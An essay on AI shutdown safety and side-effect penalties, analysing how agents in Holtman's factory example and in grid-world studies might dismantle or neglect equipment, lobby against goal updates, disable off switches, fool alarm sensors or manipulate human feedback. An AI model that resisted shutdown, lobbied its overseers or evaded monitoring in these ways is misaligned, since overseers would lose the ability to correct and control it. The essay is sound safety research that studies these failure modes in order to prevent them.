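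He illustrates the third with a hobby club whose members enjoy building petrol engines. The agent subsidises the club and puts the engines in its cars. After the button press, the agent would probably end the subsidy, but it is much less clear whether it should disband the club or stop the members from building engines with their own money.

In his later paper, Holtman expects that flexibility penalties will lead an agent with limited resources in an uncertain world to build only sub-agents that it can easily stop or redirect. He thinks a proof is largely out of reach for now, partly because models with many agents in one world become very complex. He also notes that building an unstoppable sub-agent can be a winning move in some competitions, so a rival could pressure the agent to build one and accept the penalty.

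### Safeguards outside the reward function

A penalty fails if nobody listed the right goal or if the agent predicts badly. Safeguards that don't depend on the reward function can still work in both cases.

Holtman himself proposes back-up power as one example. The agent's computer and the safety-critical sensors and actuators would have their own emergency supplies, large enough to complete a safe shutdown after a power cut. He remarks that the shutdown procedure may be hard to keep up to date once the agent starts redesigning the equipment in its factory. For example, emergency power for a cooling pump is useless if the agent has removed the pump.

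Another safeguard is to make dismantling a poor way to get materials. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an agent that might break up its input terminal for parts or scrap metal. Holtman's solution is to place the terminal far from the factory and give the agent a steady supply of parts and scrap close by, so that it always has an easier source. Designers could protect an idle production line in the same way, although the paper does not discuss this. In the dismantling example, the agent gives up 20 to take the parts from the line. If it could get equally useful parts elsewhere by giving up only 10, it would do that instead. The supply must be large enough never to run out, because an agent that could use more parts would then take them from the line.

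Designers could also protect an unused production line by adapting the zone Holtman puts around the agent's computer. He leaves five metres of mostly empty space around the computer, with sensors that raise an alarm and trigger a penalty if any new object enters. In case the agent finds a way to fool the sensors, he suggests placing a decoy button in the factory with the same sensors around it. The agent would earn a high reward for reaching the button unnoticed, and pressing it would shut the agent down. A similar zone around the production line would make it unnecessary to calculate V_E, but it would also keep out the agent's own repair robots. This use of the zone is an inference from Holtman's design.

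People would then have to maintain the line themselves. Holtman's simulations don't include a human maintenance crew, but the break-even condition suggests that a crew would prevent neglect, because the agent would no longer lose any production to upkeep. The crew would not prevent dismantling unless it could also keep the agent's robots away from the line. External auditors could check that the crew does both. Holtman notes that nuclear plants, aircraft and chemical factories often have to accept strong outside auditing to ensure that their safety layers are properly built and maintained, and he suggests similar requirements for advanced agents.

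The most direct precaution would be to keep spare equipment where the agent cannot reach it, such as a second electric line in a locked warehouse. This too is an inference. A stored line would survive a badly chosen threshold, a missing goal or a wrong prediction, but it costs money and slowly goes out of date. If the agent has meanwhile changed the factory's power supply, floor plan or control software, the stored line may no longer fit. To check, the owners would have to install it from time to time and build a few cars.

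## Penalties that do not need a list of future goals

Holtman's flexibility penalty protects only the abilities that someone has listed. Researchers who study side effects, the unwanted changes an agent makes while doing its task, have the same problem on a larger scale, because nobody can list everything that a household robot should not break. Between 2018 and 2020 they developed penalties that an agent can calculate without such a list by working out what it could still do after each action. Several of these would discourage an agent from dismantling an idle production line, but most would let it neglect the line.

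### Relative reachability

The basic approach subtracts a penalty from the ordinary reward:

r(s, a) − β × d(s′, b)

Here s′ is the state after action a, b is a baseline state, d measures how far s′ falls short of b, and β is the weight of the penalty.

A simple choice for d is whether the agent could still get back to b. This suits a robot that should leave a room as it found it, but not a factory. An agent cannot turn a finished car back into sheet steel, so ordinary production would already incur the full penalty, and scrapping a whole production line would add nothing to it.

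Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed a measure that depends on the size of the loss. They define the reachability of state y from state x as

ρ(x, y) = the expected value of γᴺ

where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y if it tries to arrive as soon as possible. At γ = 0.9, a state three steps away has a reachability of 0.73, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. Relative reachability is the average loss over all states y:

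d(s′, b) = average over y of max(ρ(b, y) − ρ(s′, y), 0)

Because of the maximum, gains in some states do not cancel losses in others.

The researchers compared the two measures in a small grid world where a box blocks the agent's path. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box into a corner, where it stays permanently. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box sideways and can still move it later. Neither route lets the agent restore the starting position exactly, so the simple measure gives both the maximum penalty. Relative reachability penalises pushing the box into the corner more, because that puts more states out of reach. On a scale from 0 for the unsafe route to 1 for the safe one, agents with the simple measure scored 0 and agents with relative reachability scored close to 1.

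Relative reachability covers an actuator if the state description includes it. Holtman's model does include the electric line, so scrapping the line would make every state with more new electric cars unreachable. The penalty then depends on the share of all states that involve such cars, which has little to do with how much people want them. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people value. They also acknowledge that the exact calculation is infeasible beyond small grid worlds, because it considers every pair of states.

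### Attainable utility preservation

*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) begins with an example close to Holtman's factory. A robotic factory assistant with a badly specified reward breaks expensive equipment. Its designers correct the reward immediately, but the equipment is still broken. The paper argues that because such equipment is useful for many goals, an agent that preserves its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals will probably preserve its ability to pursue the right one, even if nobody has specified it.

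The designers supply a set of auxiliary reward functions, which they can generate at random. For each function i, Q_i(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could collect under that function after taking action a. The penalty for a is

Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, do nothing)|

The agent divides this by a scaling factor, such as the sum of the values Q_i(s, do nothing), multiplies the result by a weight λ and subtracts that from its reward. A later version uses the average change across the auxiliary functions and leaves out the scaling factor.

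The absolute value also penalises the agent for becoming more capable. Suppose the agent predicts that people will switch it off if it does nothing. It cannot earn reward under any goal while it is off, so avoiding shutdown would increase almost every Q_i, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this.

### Choosing a baseline

Researchers have mainly used three baselines. The starting-state baseline is the state of the world when the agent started running. The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since it started. The stepwise inaction baseline, which Turner and colleagues introduced, is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing in the latest step only.

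Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of baselines and measures with simple learning agents. They trained each agent for 10,000 episodes, repeated the training 20 times and chose the best of eight penalty weights.

In one world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Agents that used relative reachability or attainable utility with the starting-state baseline took the dish off the belt, because the customer eating it would have removed options that existed at the start. The researchers call this interference. These agents scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

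In another, the agent earns a reward for saving a vase from falling off the end of a belt. With the inaction baseline, the agent incurs a penalty for as long as the vase is intact, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. Under most versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt, which is called offsetting. The stepwise baseline avoided both problems.

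In the 2019 tests of attainable utility preservation, agents used 30 random auxiliary functions in five grid worlds and planned nine steps ahead. Only the version that combined the stepwise baseline with absolute changes behaved well in all five worlds. In further tests, five auxiliary functions were enough. Relative reachability failed in two worlds, but Turner and colleagues expect it would pass with the same baseline and absolute changes. If so, these two choices matter more than whether the agent counts reachable states or attainable rewards.

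The stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact at the next step, and by the time it breaks, the baseline already includes the broken vase. The usual remedy is to simulate several further steps of inaction, both after the action and after doing nothing, and compare the results.

### Results in a larger world

The grid worlds had only dozens of states. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used SafeLife, a game with billions of states based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live and die by fixed rules. The agent earned reward for creating or removing certain cells. The researchers measured how much it disturbed green cells, which did not affect its reward.

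The penalty used just one auxiliary function. The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress each observation into a single number, which then served as the auxiliary reward. The table compares the resulting agent with one that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|
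| Creating cells, easy version | 28% | Slightly higher |
| Creating cells, with more green cells present | 63% | Lower |
| Creating cells, while others appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Removing cells | About 75% | Similar |

The penalty reduced side effects in every task, but by very different amounts. Increasing its final weight from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at still higher weights the agent stopped moving.

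According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have instead studied the side effects of language-model agents mostly in evaluations, for example by having a model imitate the real tools, and seldom in training.

### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, argue that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else afterwards in the same surroundings. This is also why over-specialisation matters. They give the agent a bonus for every future task it could still do:

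bonus(s) = β × D(s) × average over i of V_i(s)

Each task i is to reach a particular state, and V_i(s) is the expected value of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps the agent would need to get there from s. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. The designers set β as high as they can without preventing the agent from completing its current task.

On its own, the bonus gives the agent a reason to interfere, for example by taking food away from a person so that it remains available for later tasks. The researchers therefore add an imaginary reference agent, which starts each future task from the state that inaction would have produced. The real agent gets credit only when both have reached the goal. In a world without chance, V_i(s) then becomes

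min(V_i(s), V_i(b))

so the agent gains nothing by being more capable than it would have been after doing nothing. This produces the same incentives as relative reachability. The researchers also prove that, if such an agent has no other task, it can do no better than to follow the baseline.

In grid-world tests, a bonus for reversibility failed when the task required an irreversible action. The future-task bonus without a baseline led to interference, and the version with a baseline avoided both interference and side effects.

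Krakovna and colleagues recommend measuring inaction from the start of the episode rather than step by step. In their example, an agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. The stepwise method penalises opening the door, but once the door is open, inaction would lead to a broken vase, so the agent has no reason to close it. Similarly, an agent that had opened the housing of an electric line to get past it would have no reason to close the housing before dust ruined the motors.

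### Empowerment

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it later senses:

empowerment(s) = max over p of I(A; S′)

Here p is a way of choosing actions at random, A is the chosen action and S′ is what the agent later observes. I is the mutual information between A and S′, the number of bits the observation reveals about the action. In a world without chance, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can bring about and tell apart. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) mentions empowerment as one way to measure an agent's control, which approaches zero for systems that can only observe.

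Suppose the factory agent can build ten petrol cars, build ten electric cars or do nothing. With three possible outcomes, its empowerment over one step is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Without the electric line, it has two outcomes and 1 bit. But if parts from the line let it build either ten or twelve petrol cars, it has three outcomes and 1.58 bits again. A penalty for losing empowerment would then be zero, even though the electric line is gone. Krakovna and colleagues make the same objection with an agent that destroys a vase but gains another option.

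An agent that maximised its empowerment would have some reason to keep its equipment, but it would also have a reason to interfere with other people. Turner and colleagues cite an earlier proposal to minimise empowerment instead, on the grounds that agents with more control tend to cause larger side effects. This could be worse for idle equipment, because an agent could reduce its empowerment by dismantling its own actuators. Turner and colleagues also object that the measure depends too much on how designers encode the actions.

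### Protecting the environment or the equipment

Holtman distinguishes his penalty from attainable utility preservation by its purpose, which is to preserve the flexibility of the agent's own sensors and actuators, not necessarily to protect the wider environment from irreversible damage. The experiments on attainable utility preservation support this distinction, because they concern vases, boxes, people and green cells, and the agents never lose any of their own abilities to act except by being switched off.

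The formulas treat the agent's arm and a vase alike. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes attainable utility preservation and the future-task method as protecting the agent's own options, though they can also be described as protecting the environment. Both descriptions are reasonable, because V_i and Q_i measure what this particular agent could achieve. The penalties cover an idle production line if the agent could run it and an auxiliary goal requires it, but they may not cover a valve that only people can turn, even if a safe shutdown depends on it.

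Random goals may not cover the electric line in a large factory. In a small grid world, a random reward function assigns a number to every state, so losing access to any state can affect the penalty. The SafeLife method instead learns its auxiliary function from random exploration. If the factory agent never runs the electric line while exploring, that function may not respond when the line disappears.

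Turner and colleagues suggest that it is more reliable to train the agent on several jobs, including making widgets with the equipment, and then use what it learned about each job as the auxiliary functions. In the car factory, people could have the agent build electric cars for a while before giving it the petrol payload. This would probably protect the line well, but people would have to name electric cars in advance.

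### A worked example with twenty goals

Suppose the factory agent has 20 auxiliary goals, and only one of them, building electric cars, needs the electric line. At γ = 0.9, dismantling the line reduces the value the agent could achieve under that goal from 100 to 0. The average change over the 20 goals is 100 / 20 = 5, so dismantling costs the agent 5λ. In the earlier example it gains 16 by dismantling the line, so the penalty prevents this if

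5λ > 16, or λ > 3.2

The calculation assumes that the agent knows these values exactly, that nobody can rebuild the line and that the other 19 values stay the same. It also assumes that the penalty applies once, as with the stepwise baseline, and that the value of the line counts from the next step. The required weight changes considerably if some of these figures change:

| Change to the example | Smallest weight that works |
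|---|---|
| None | 3.2 |
| Five of the 20 goals need the line | 0.64 |
| One of 100 goals needs the line | 16 |
| Rebuilding the line would take five steps | 7.8 |
| The discount factor is 0.99 | 7.5 |
| Another auxiliary goal is to build petrol cars | 2.3 |

In the last case, the scrapped parts make the agent better at building petrol cars, and the absolute form of the penalty counts this improvement too. With the original scaling factor, and assuming every auxiliary goal is worth 100, the required weight rises from 3.2 to 320. A weight that worked in one implementation is therefore a poor guide to the weight needed in another.

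Unlike Holtman's threshold of 5, this penalty grows with every bit of electric capacity the agent removes, so the agent cannot strip 95% of the line without being penalised. However, the weight λ is hard to choose without knowing how many goals depend on each machine. If λ is too low, the agent scraps the line, and if it is too high, the agent may stop working. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adjusts the weight of a similar penalty while the agent runs, increasing it after harmful outcomes and reducing it after safe ones. This can keep the average rate of harm close to a target, but the adjustment would come too late for a factory that has just lost its only electric line.

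### Why inaction baselines miss neglect

In Holtman's maintenance simulation, the electric line breaks down at step 10 unless the agent does maintenance at step 3. The line therefore also breaks down in the inaction baseline, where the agent does nothing. An agent that builds petrol cars and ignores the line leaves it in the same condition as in the baseline, so the penalty for neglect is zero regardless of its weight. The stepwise baseline gives the same result.

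Attainable utility preservation can even discourage the maintenance. After step 3, an electric-car agent could earn about 90 over the rest of the factory's 25 steps if the line has had its maintenance, or 47 if it has not. The agent already gives up 20 in reward to do the work, and with 20 goals and a weight of 3.2, this improvement adds a penalty of about 7. A penalty on losses alone would not count the improvement, but it would give the agent no reason to do the maintenance.

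Neglect also lowers the penalty for dismantling. Once the line is beyond repair, it is worth nothing under the electric payload, so taking it apart changes none of the 20 values. An agent facing a high penalty for dismantling could let the line fail and collect the parts afterwards. If it did this at the tenth step in a factory that runs indefinitely, under an unchanged petrol payload, it would still gain about 6 instead of 16.

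Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the general problem with an agent driving on a winding road. If the agent did nothing, the car would crash and any coffee in it would spill, so a penalty based on inaction would not count coffee that the agent spilled. They suggest a better default, such as following the road, but note that it is hard to define one that suits every task. For the factory, the default could be a standard maintenance schedule. The agent would then incur a penalty for letting the electric line fall below the condition that routine maintenance would have preserved, but somebody would have to write a schedule that includes the line.

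A fixed threshold such as Holtman's avoids the problem because it depends only on what the factory can do now, regardless of the cause. A starting-state baseline also penalises neglect. With the same 20 goals, a broken line would incur a penalty of 5λ at every step from the tenth onward. In a factory that runs indefinitely, these penalties total about 24λ when discounted back to the third step, so setting λ to 0.84 would make the agent give up a reward of 20 to do the maintenance.

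With either penalty, an agent would lose reward if people decided to retire the electric line themselves, and it might try to stop them, as the grid-world agents stopped the sushi from reaching the customer. People could first upload a payload without the penalty, and an agent with the balancing term has no reason to resist the upload. But they would have to remember to do this before every such change.

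| What the agent compares the present with | Covers dismantling | Covers neglect | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed threshold | Yes | Yes | Somebody must name the goal, and the agent may stop people from retiring the equipment |
| The starting state | Yes | Yes | The agent may resist any change that reduces its options |
| Inaction since the start | Yes | No | The agent may undo its own improvements |
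| Inaction in the latest step | Yes | No | The agent need not prevent delayed damage that it has already set in motion |

Newer designs have not settled this trade-off. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) still uses the stepwise baseline, because that baseline does not penalise the agent for changes the agent did not cause. But nobody causes an idle machine to decay, so the agent is not penalised for letting it happen, even though only the agent can prevent it.

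### The Core Safety Values design

Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* combines attainable utility preservation with a strict ranking of objectives. It studies a game between an assistant and a person, neither of whom may know the full state of the world. In each round the assistant can act immediately, wait for approval or shut itself down. If it waits, the person either lets it act or switches it off. The assistant receives five separate scores, in this order of priority:

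1. Deference: +1 for waiting for approval, and −1 for acting without it or shutting itself down.
2. Switch access: a penalty for changing the probability that the off switch works.
3. Truthfulness: +1 if all its messages are true, and −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact: a penalty for changing what is possible in the world.
5. Task reward: the ordinary goal, worth between −B and B.

The assistant adds up the scores after multiplying them by weights α₁ to α₅. The ranking comes from gaps between the weights. For example, lying reduces the truthfulness score by 2, so Nayebi requires

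2α₃ > α₄ + 2Bα₅

The right-hand side is the most that the assistant could gain from the low-impact score and the task together. Another condition is

c × α₄ > 2Bα₅

which means that an action with an impact of at least c costs more than the task reward could make up in one round.

The low-impact score extends attainable utility preservation to an agent that cannot see the whole state:

impact = average over i of |E[u_i after doing nothing] − E[u_i after the action]|

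Each u_i is a number between 0 and 1 that directly describes a feature of the state, such as whether people could still switch the assistant off. E is the expected value according to the assistant's beliefs.

Nayebi proves that, in a single round, an optimal assistant waits for approval, keeps the off switch working, tells the truth, minimises its impact and only then pursues its task. The proof assumes that the task reward is bounded and that the gaps between the weights are large enough. If the assistant makes small errors in estimating its scores or in planning, the bound on its chance of breaking a safety rule grows in proportion to those errors. To show that people also benefit, Nayebi has to assume that the person switches the assistant off whenever its proposed action seems worse than shutdown.

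The design gives an idle production line some protection, because the assistant has to ask before dismantling it. However, refusing also switches the assistant off permanently, since the game has no way to reject one proposal and continue. If the person approves, only the low-impact score protects the line. The proofs do not require any particular u_i, and the first version of the paper mentions preserving the power supply only as an example. An assistant could therefore satisfy the theorem even if none of its u_i concerned the electric line.

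Suppose designers do include "the electric line works" as one of 20 such measures. Dismantling the line then has an impact of 1/20 = 0.05. If B is 24 and the task has a weight of 1, the gap condition requires α₄ to exceed 960. With α₄ = 1,000, dismantling the line incurs a penalty of 50, which is more than the 16 the assistant would gain at γ = 0.9. But at γ = 0.99 it would gain 376, so it would propose dismantling the line despite the penalty. This happens because the weights are only large enough to outweigh the most the task can yield in one round, and the gains accumulate over hundreds of rounds.

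Nayebi does have a theorem for many rounds, which requires larger margins between the weights. The margin for the low-impact score must exceed

2Mγ / (1 − γ)

where M = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅. That margin is always smaller than α₄, and the other conditions make M larger than 4.5α₄. The requirement can therefore hold only if γ is below 0.1. In the factory example, dismantling pays only when γ is above 0.83, so the theorem covers only agents too impatient to dismantle the line in the first place. A more patient assistant might still behave safely, but this theorem does not establish it.

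Neglect is a bigger gap, because the version published in February 2026 uses the stepwise inaction baseline, under which the assistant incurs no penalty when the line decays by itself. The first version, from July 2025, compared the predicted state with the present one, because it assumed that doing nothing leaves the world unchanged. It would have counted the decay towards the penalty, but also every change that people made.

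The higher-ranked scores do not protect the electric line from neglect, because an assistant can ask in every round for permission to build petrol cars without mentioning that the electric line needs maintenance. It still gets the full score for truthfulness as long as everything it says is true. To protect the line, designers would have to include its upkeep in the task reward or add a fixed threshold for its condition to one of the safety scores.

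## Letting the agent plan for a change of goal

Designers could do without penalties if the agent had its own reason to keep equipment for later goals. Holtman's baseline agent has one, because it will receive the rewards that the next payload specifies. In his simulations, it knows exactly when people will upload that payload. A real agent would have to estimate how likely the change is, and would keep an idle machine only if the estimate were high enough.

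### How likely the update has to be

Suppose the factory runs indefinitely without a balancing term and the agent cannot lobby. After each step, there is a chance q that people permanently switch the payload to electric cars. The figures below follow from Holtman's rewards and the earlier dismantling example, not from his simulations.

If the agent keeps the electric line, it earns 20 in the present step. At the next step it is either in the same position as before or has a working electric factory worth 100. The worth K of keeping the line is therefore

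K = 20 + 0.9 × ((1 − q) × K + q × 100)

which gives

K = (20 + 90q) / (0.1 + 0.9q)

If the agent dismantles the line, it earns nothing in the first step, 24 in each later step until the update, and nothing after that. This is worth

D = 21.6(1 − q) / (0.1 + 0.9q)

Both have the same denominator, so the agent keeps the line if 20 + 90q is greater than 21.6(1 − q), which is true when q is above about 1.4%.

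| Chance of the update per step | Worth of keeping the line | Worth of dismantling it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 216 |
| 1% | 192 | 196 |
| 2% | 185 | 179 |
| 5% | 169 | 142 |
| 10% | 153 | 102 |

At a 1.4% chance per step, people would upload the new payload after about 70 steps on average. If a step lasts a week, an agent that expects the change in about a year keeps the line, and one that expects it in about two years scraps it. Foresight alone therefore does not protect equipment that would be needed only after an unlikely update.

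The agent's patience affects the break-even chance less than the salvage value does. With the same salvage gain of 4 per step, the break-even chance is at most about 1.5% at any discount factor, and it falls to 0.4% at 0.99. A more patient agent gains more from the scrapped parts, but it loses even more if it cannot build electric cars later. If the parts added 8 per step, the agent would keep the line only if the chance exceeded 4.5%.

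The threshold also rises if people might want many different things. Suppose an update is equally likely to set any of 20 goals, only one of which requires the electric line, and the scrapped parts are useless for the others. The chance of an update then has to exceed 6.1% per step.

Upkeep raises the threshold as well. If the agent must give up one petrol car per step to stop the line from failing, it does so only if q exceeds 2.2%. If it could also dismantle the line, the threshold would be 3.2%.

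### Why foresight brings back lobbying

The agent's total from keeping the line falls as the update becomes more likely, so the agent gains by making the update less likely. Permanently reducing the chance from 2% to 1% would raise its best total from 185 to 196, a gain worth more than five petrol cars. At 1%, the agent also does better by scrapping the line, so successful lobbying would remove its reason to keep the line.

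The same thing can happen when the agent knows the date of the update. In the earlier example, where the update came after the sixth step, the baseline agent kept the line because it could not lobby. If it instead has a lobbying power of 1, each round of lobbying means one fewer petrol car and delays the update by one step. The agent can then dismantle the line immediately, lobby at every step from the sixth onward and earn 22 per step for ever. This earns a total of 204, compared with 188 for keeping the line and lobbying, and 147 for keeping the line and accepting the update. So the baseline agent's foresight protects the line only if people are hard enough to influence.

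A theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which Thorstad sets out, suggests that this conflict is general. Thornley considers an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, make a press less likely or press the button itself. Under six assumptions, the agent reliably prevents a press if it prefers the future it expects without one, and causes a press if it prefers the future it expects with one. An agent that plans for its next goal has to compare these two futures, and in the factory example it values them at 200 and 100.

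One of the assumptions is that the agent cares only about results, not about whether it has tampered with the button. Thorstad notes that some natural replies to Thornley reject this assumption. Designers could then let the agent plan ahead and give it a separate reason not to interfere with the button, but that reason would have to outweigh everything the agent could gain by lobbying.

### Paying part of the balancing term

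Holtman tried a compromise in his simulation of the second petrol line. He had the container reward function pay only 90% of the balancing term, so that at the update the agent could expect

0.9 × V_old + 0.1 × V_new

The agent then gave some weight to what would happen after the button press. It built only a second line that it could stop, whereas with full balancing it was indifferent to whether it could stop the line. But it lobbied twice before the press, compared with almost every step for the baseline agent. It still sent the stop signal only after the press.

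Holtman did not run his maintenance test with 90% of the balancing term, but his formulas imply that the agent would do the maintenance in the 2019 factory. Maintenance there means making one fewer petrol car, a loss of 2. Saving the electric line is worth about 39 to an agent that gives the new payload full weight, so it is worth 3.9 to this agent, which gives it a tenth of that weight. In the 2020 factory, where maintenance means a loss of 20, designers would have to use less than about half of the balancing term for the agent to do it.

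Partial balancing does less to prevent dismantling. If the agent cannot lobby and the update comes after the sixth step, 90% compensation makes keeping the line worth 195 and scrapping it 203. The agent keeps the line only if the compensation is below about 78%. If the agent has a lobbying power of 1, it does best to scrap the line at any level of compensation, then accept the update if the compensation is above about 91% or lobby against it if the compensation is lower. The compromise is therefore useful for cheap upkeep and for choosing sub-agents, but not for equipment with a high salvage value.

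### Agents that are unsure what people want

Another approach is to make the agent pursue what people want while leaving it uncertain what that is. It then has a reason to consult them before it does something irreversible. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this with a robot considering an action. The action is worth U to a person, but the robot knows only how likely the different values of U are. Like Nayebi's assistant, it can act immediately, wait for approval or switch itself off, which is worth 0.

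The robot's incentive to wait is the expected value of waiting minus that of its next best option. A perfectly rational person allows the action if U is not negative and otherwise switches the robot off. The incentive is then the smaller of these two amounts:

P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0]

P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0]

Neither can be negative, so the robot never gains by disabling its off switch. If it thinks U could be positive or negative, it strictly prefers to wait.

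Suppose the robot proposes to dismantle the electric line. Doing so benefits people by 16 if they never want electric cars and harms them by 100 if they do. If the robot thinks there is a 5% chance that they will, acting immediately is worth 10.2 on average and waiting is worth 15.2. So the robot asks first, and people who expect to want electric cars can save the line.

This incentive disappears as the robot becomes confident. Asking carries no penalty in the game, but a question that delayed the work by one step would reduce the benefit from 16 to 14.4. The robot would then ask only if it put the chance that people will want electric cars above 1.6%. Suppose it starts at 10%, and each order for petrol cars is half as likely if people will later want electric ones. After three such orders, its estimate falls to 1.4%, and it scraps the line without asking.

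People also make mistakes, which weakens the incentive further. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a person who usually chooses well but is more likely to err when little is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

σ² × (average rise in the chance of approval per unit of U) − |μ| × (chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess)

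The first part grows with the robot's uncertainty and with the person's ability to tell good actions from bad ones. The second part is what the robot would lose if people pressed the switch at random. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off, because the car knows what to do and the child's decision carries little information. For the same reason, a factory agent that is sure of its plan may not consult a manager who often makes mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for a robot that learns a person's preferences from signals. If the person is not fully rational, the robot might leave its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain.

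In the calculations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, so designers cannot simply make it as uncertain as possible. Extra uncertainty makes the robot more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. The results assume that the person is the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot has other sources, it might disable its switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

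The game also doesn't cover neglect, because the robot asks only about actions it proposes to take, and it can let a line slowly decay without proposing anything. An agent that cared about people's future wishes could still maintain the line, but only if it thought those wishes were likely enough to make the maintenance worthwhile.

### When the agent learns the wrong thing

Uncertainty helps only if the agent is uncertain about the right things. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) constructed cases in which the agent lacks this uncertainty. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), an agent tries to maximise a person's reward while inferring that reward from the person's behaviour.

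In Carey's example, a risky action is worth 2 or −50 to people, with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. There is a 10% chance that a programming error has reversed a sign in the agent's reward function. The faulty agent values the risky action at 2 or 54, so it takes that action whatever people tell it. Adding a shutdown command does not help, because the agent already treats its own estimate as better than their instructions. Programming it to obey the command regardless raises the best expected result for people to 0.9. But the faulty agent will avoid situations in which people could give the command, if it can.

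Carey then compensates the agent for shutting down, using a simple form of indifference. The faulty agent lets people stop it if avoiding the shutdown button reduces its reward even slightly, but not if avoiding the button increases its reward slightly. Carey suggests that such an increase could come from reusing the button's physical or computational resources. The same example can describe an agent that removes the actuators it would need for the safe action and for shutting down. Whether it removes them again depends on their salvage value, and even a tiny amount is enough.

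Carey concludes that people need a small shutdown module, with code simple enough to verify, that works even if the rest of the agent is badly wrong. The agent should have no reason to damage the module and "some small incentive" to keep it. For equipment with salvage value, that incentive must be larger than the value of the parts.

Carey's model also treats people's preferences as fixed. The people in Holtman's factory wanted petrol cars at first, so an agent that assumed fixed preferences could learn their wishes perfectly and still scrap the electric line. To protect the line, the agent has to be uncertain about what people will want later. Whether it keeps the line then depends, as with the baseline agent, on how likely it thinks a change is.

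Holtman suggests combining an agent that learns from human feedback with his safety layer, which would act as an independent off switch. If the payload rewards the agent for doing whatever people want as their wishes develop, a new wish does not require a new payload, so planning blindness would not stop the agent from keeping the line. But the balancing term applies only when the payload changes, so it would not stop the agent from influencing those wishes. In his earlier paper, Holtman warns that learning agents may manipulate people into giving feedback that makes high scores easier to reach.

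### What human control requires of the equipment

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define what it takes for people to stay in charge of an agent. In their model, the agent acts, a person may request a shutdown, and the agent acts again. The model treats the agent's decision to obey as separate from the shutdown itself, because something it did earlier may have made shutting down impossible. Hudson's transformation guarantees only the first of their three conditions:

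- **Obedience:** if the person requests a shutdown, the agent and any sub-agents really do shut down.
- **Vigilance:** the person requests a shutdown whenever they would expect to be worse off letting the agent continue.
- **Caution:** the expected value to the person of a shutdown is at least 0, which stands for a neutral result.

Obedience protects the devices that carry out a shutdown, because an agent that removes a valve it needs to stop a process can no longer obey. Caution protects the cooling pump. Without the pump, stopping the plant could be more dangerous than letting it run, so even a vigilant person would not request a shutdown. Carey and Everitt added caution to prevent agents from making themselves indispensable in this way.

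This protection is limited because caution depends on total expected value. An agent that had already done people 50 units of good could count as cautious even if shutting it down without the pump did them 40 units of harm. None of the three conditions protects the electric line, since an agent can shut down safely without one.

Carey and Everitt also call an agent non-obstructive if people whose preferences have changed would do at least as well with it as they would by shutting it down. They prove that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to this property, provided that the change leaves people vigilant. The property does not guarantee that the agent will keep the electric line, because it compares the agent only with a shutdown. If people come to want electric cars and the agent stands idle because it has no line, they are no worse off than if they had shut it down.

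The table applies four algorithms from the paper to the factory. The last column is an inference from their formulas.

| Algorithm | How the agent chooses | Reason to keep equipment needed only for shutdown | Reason to keep the electric line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Plans its first action as if no shutdown request will come | No | No |
| Causal indifference | Plans for both a request and no request, with fixed weights | Yes | Only if designers include electric cars as a second goal |
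| CIRL | Maximises what it believes people want | If it expects a shutdown and knows that people want it to be safe | If it thinks people are likely enough to want electric cars |
| Constrained optimisation | Maximises its reward subject to obedience, vigilance and caution | Yes, except where other benefits offset the harm | No |

Holtman's balancing term belongs to a family of methods called utility indifference. Carey and Everitt's guarantee for utility indifference assumes that the agent will still be able to obey after any first action. A reviewer therefore cannot use the guarantee to show that the agent will preserve its shutdown equipment.

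### Planning with a chance the agent cannot change

Causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor discussed in 2016, comes closest to combining the baseline agent's foresight with indifference to the update. The agent picks the plan with the highest

E[R_N | do(no request)] + E[R_S | do(request)]

R_N is the agent's normal reward, and R_S is its reward for responding properly to a request. The word "do" means that the agent evaluates each case as if something outside its control had settled whether the person makes a request. The agent therefore gains nothing by lobbying the person, but it has a reason to prepare for a request because its evaluation includes the case in which the person makes one.

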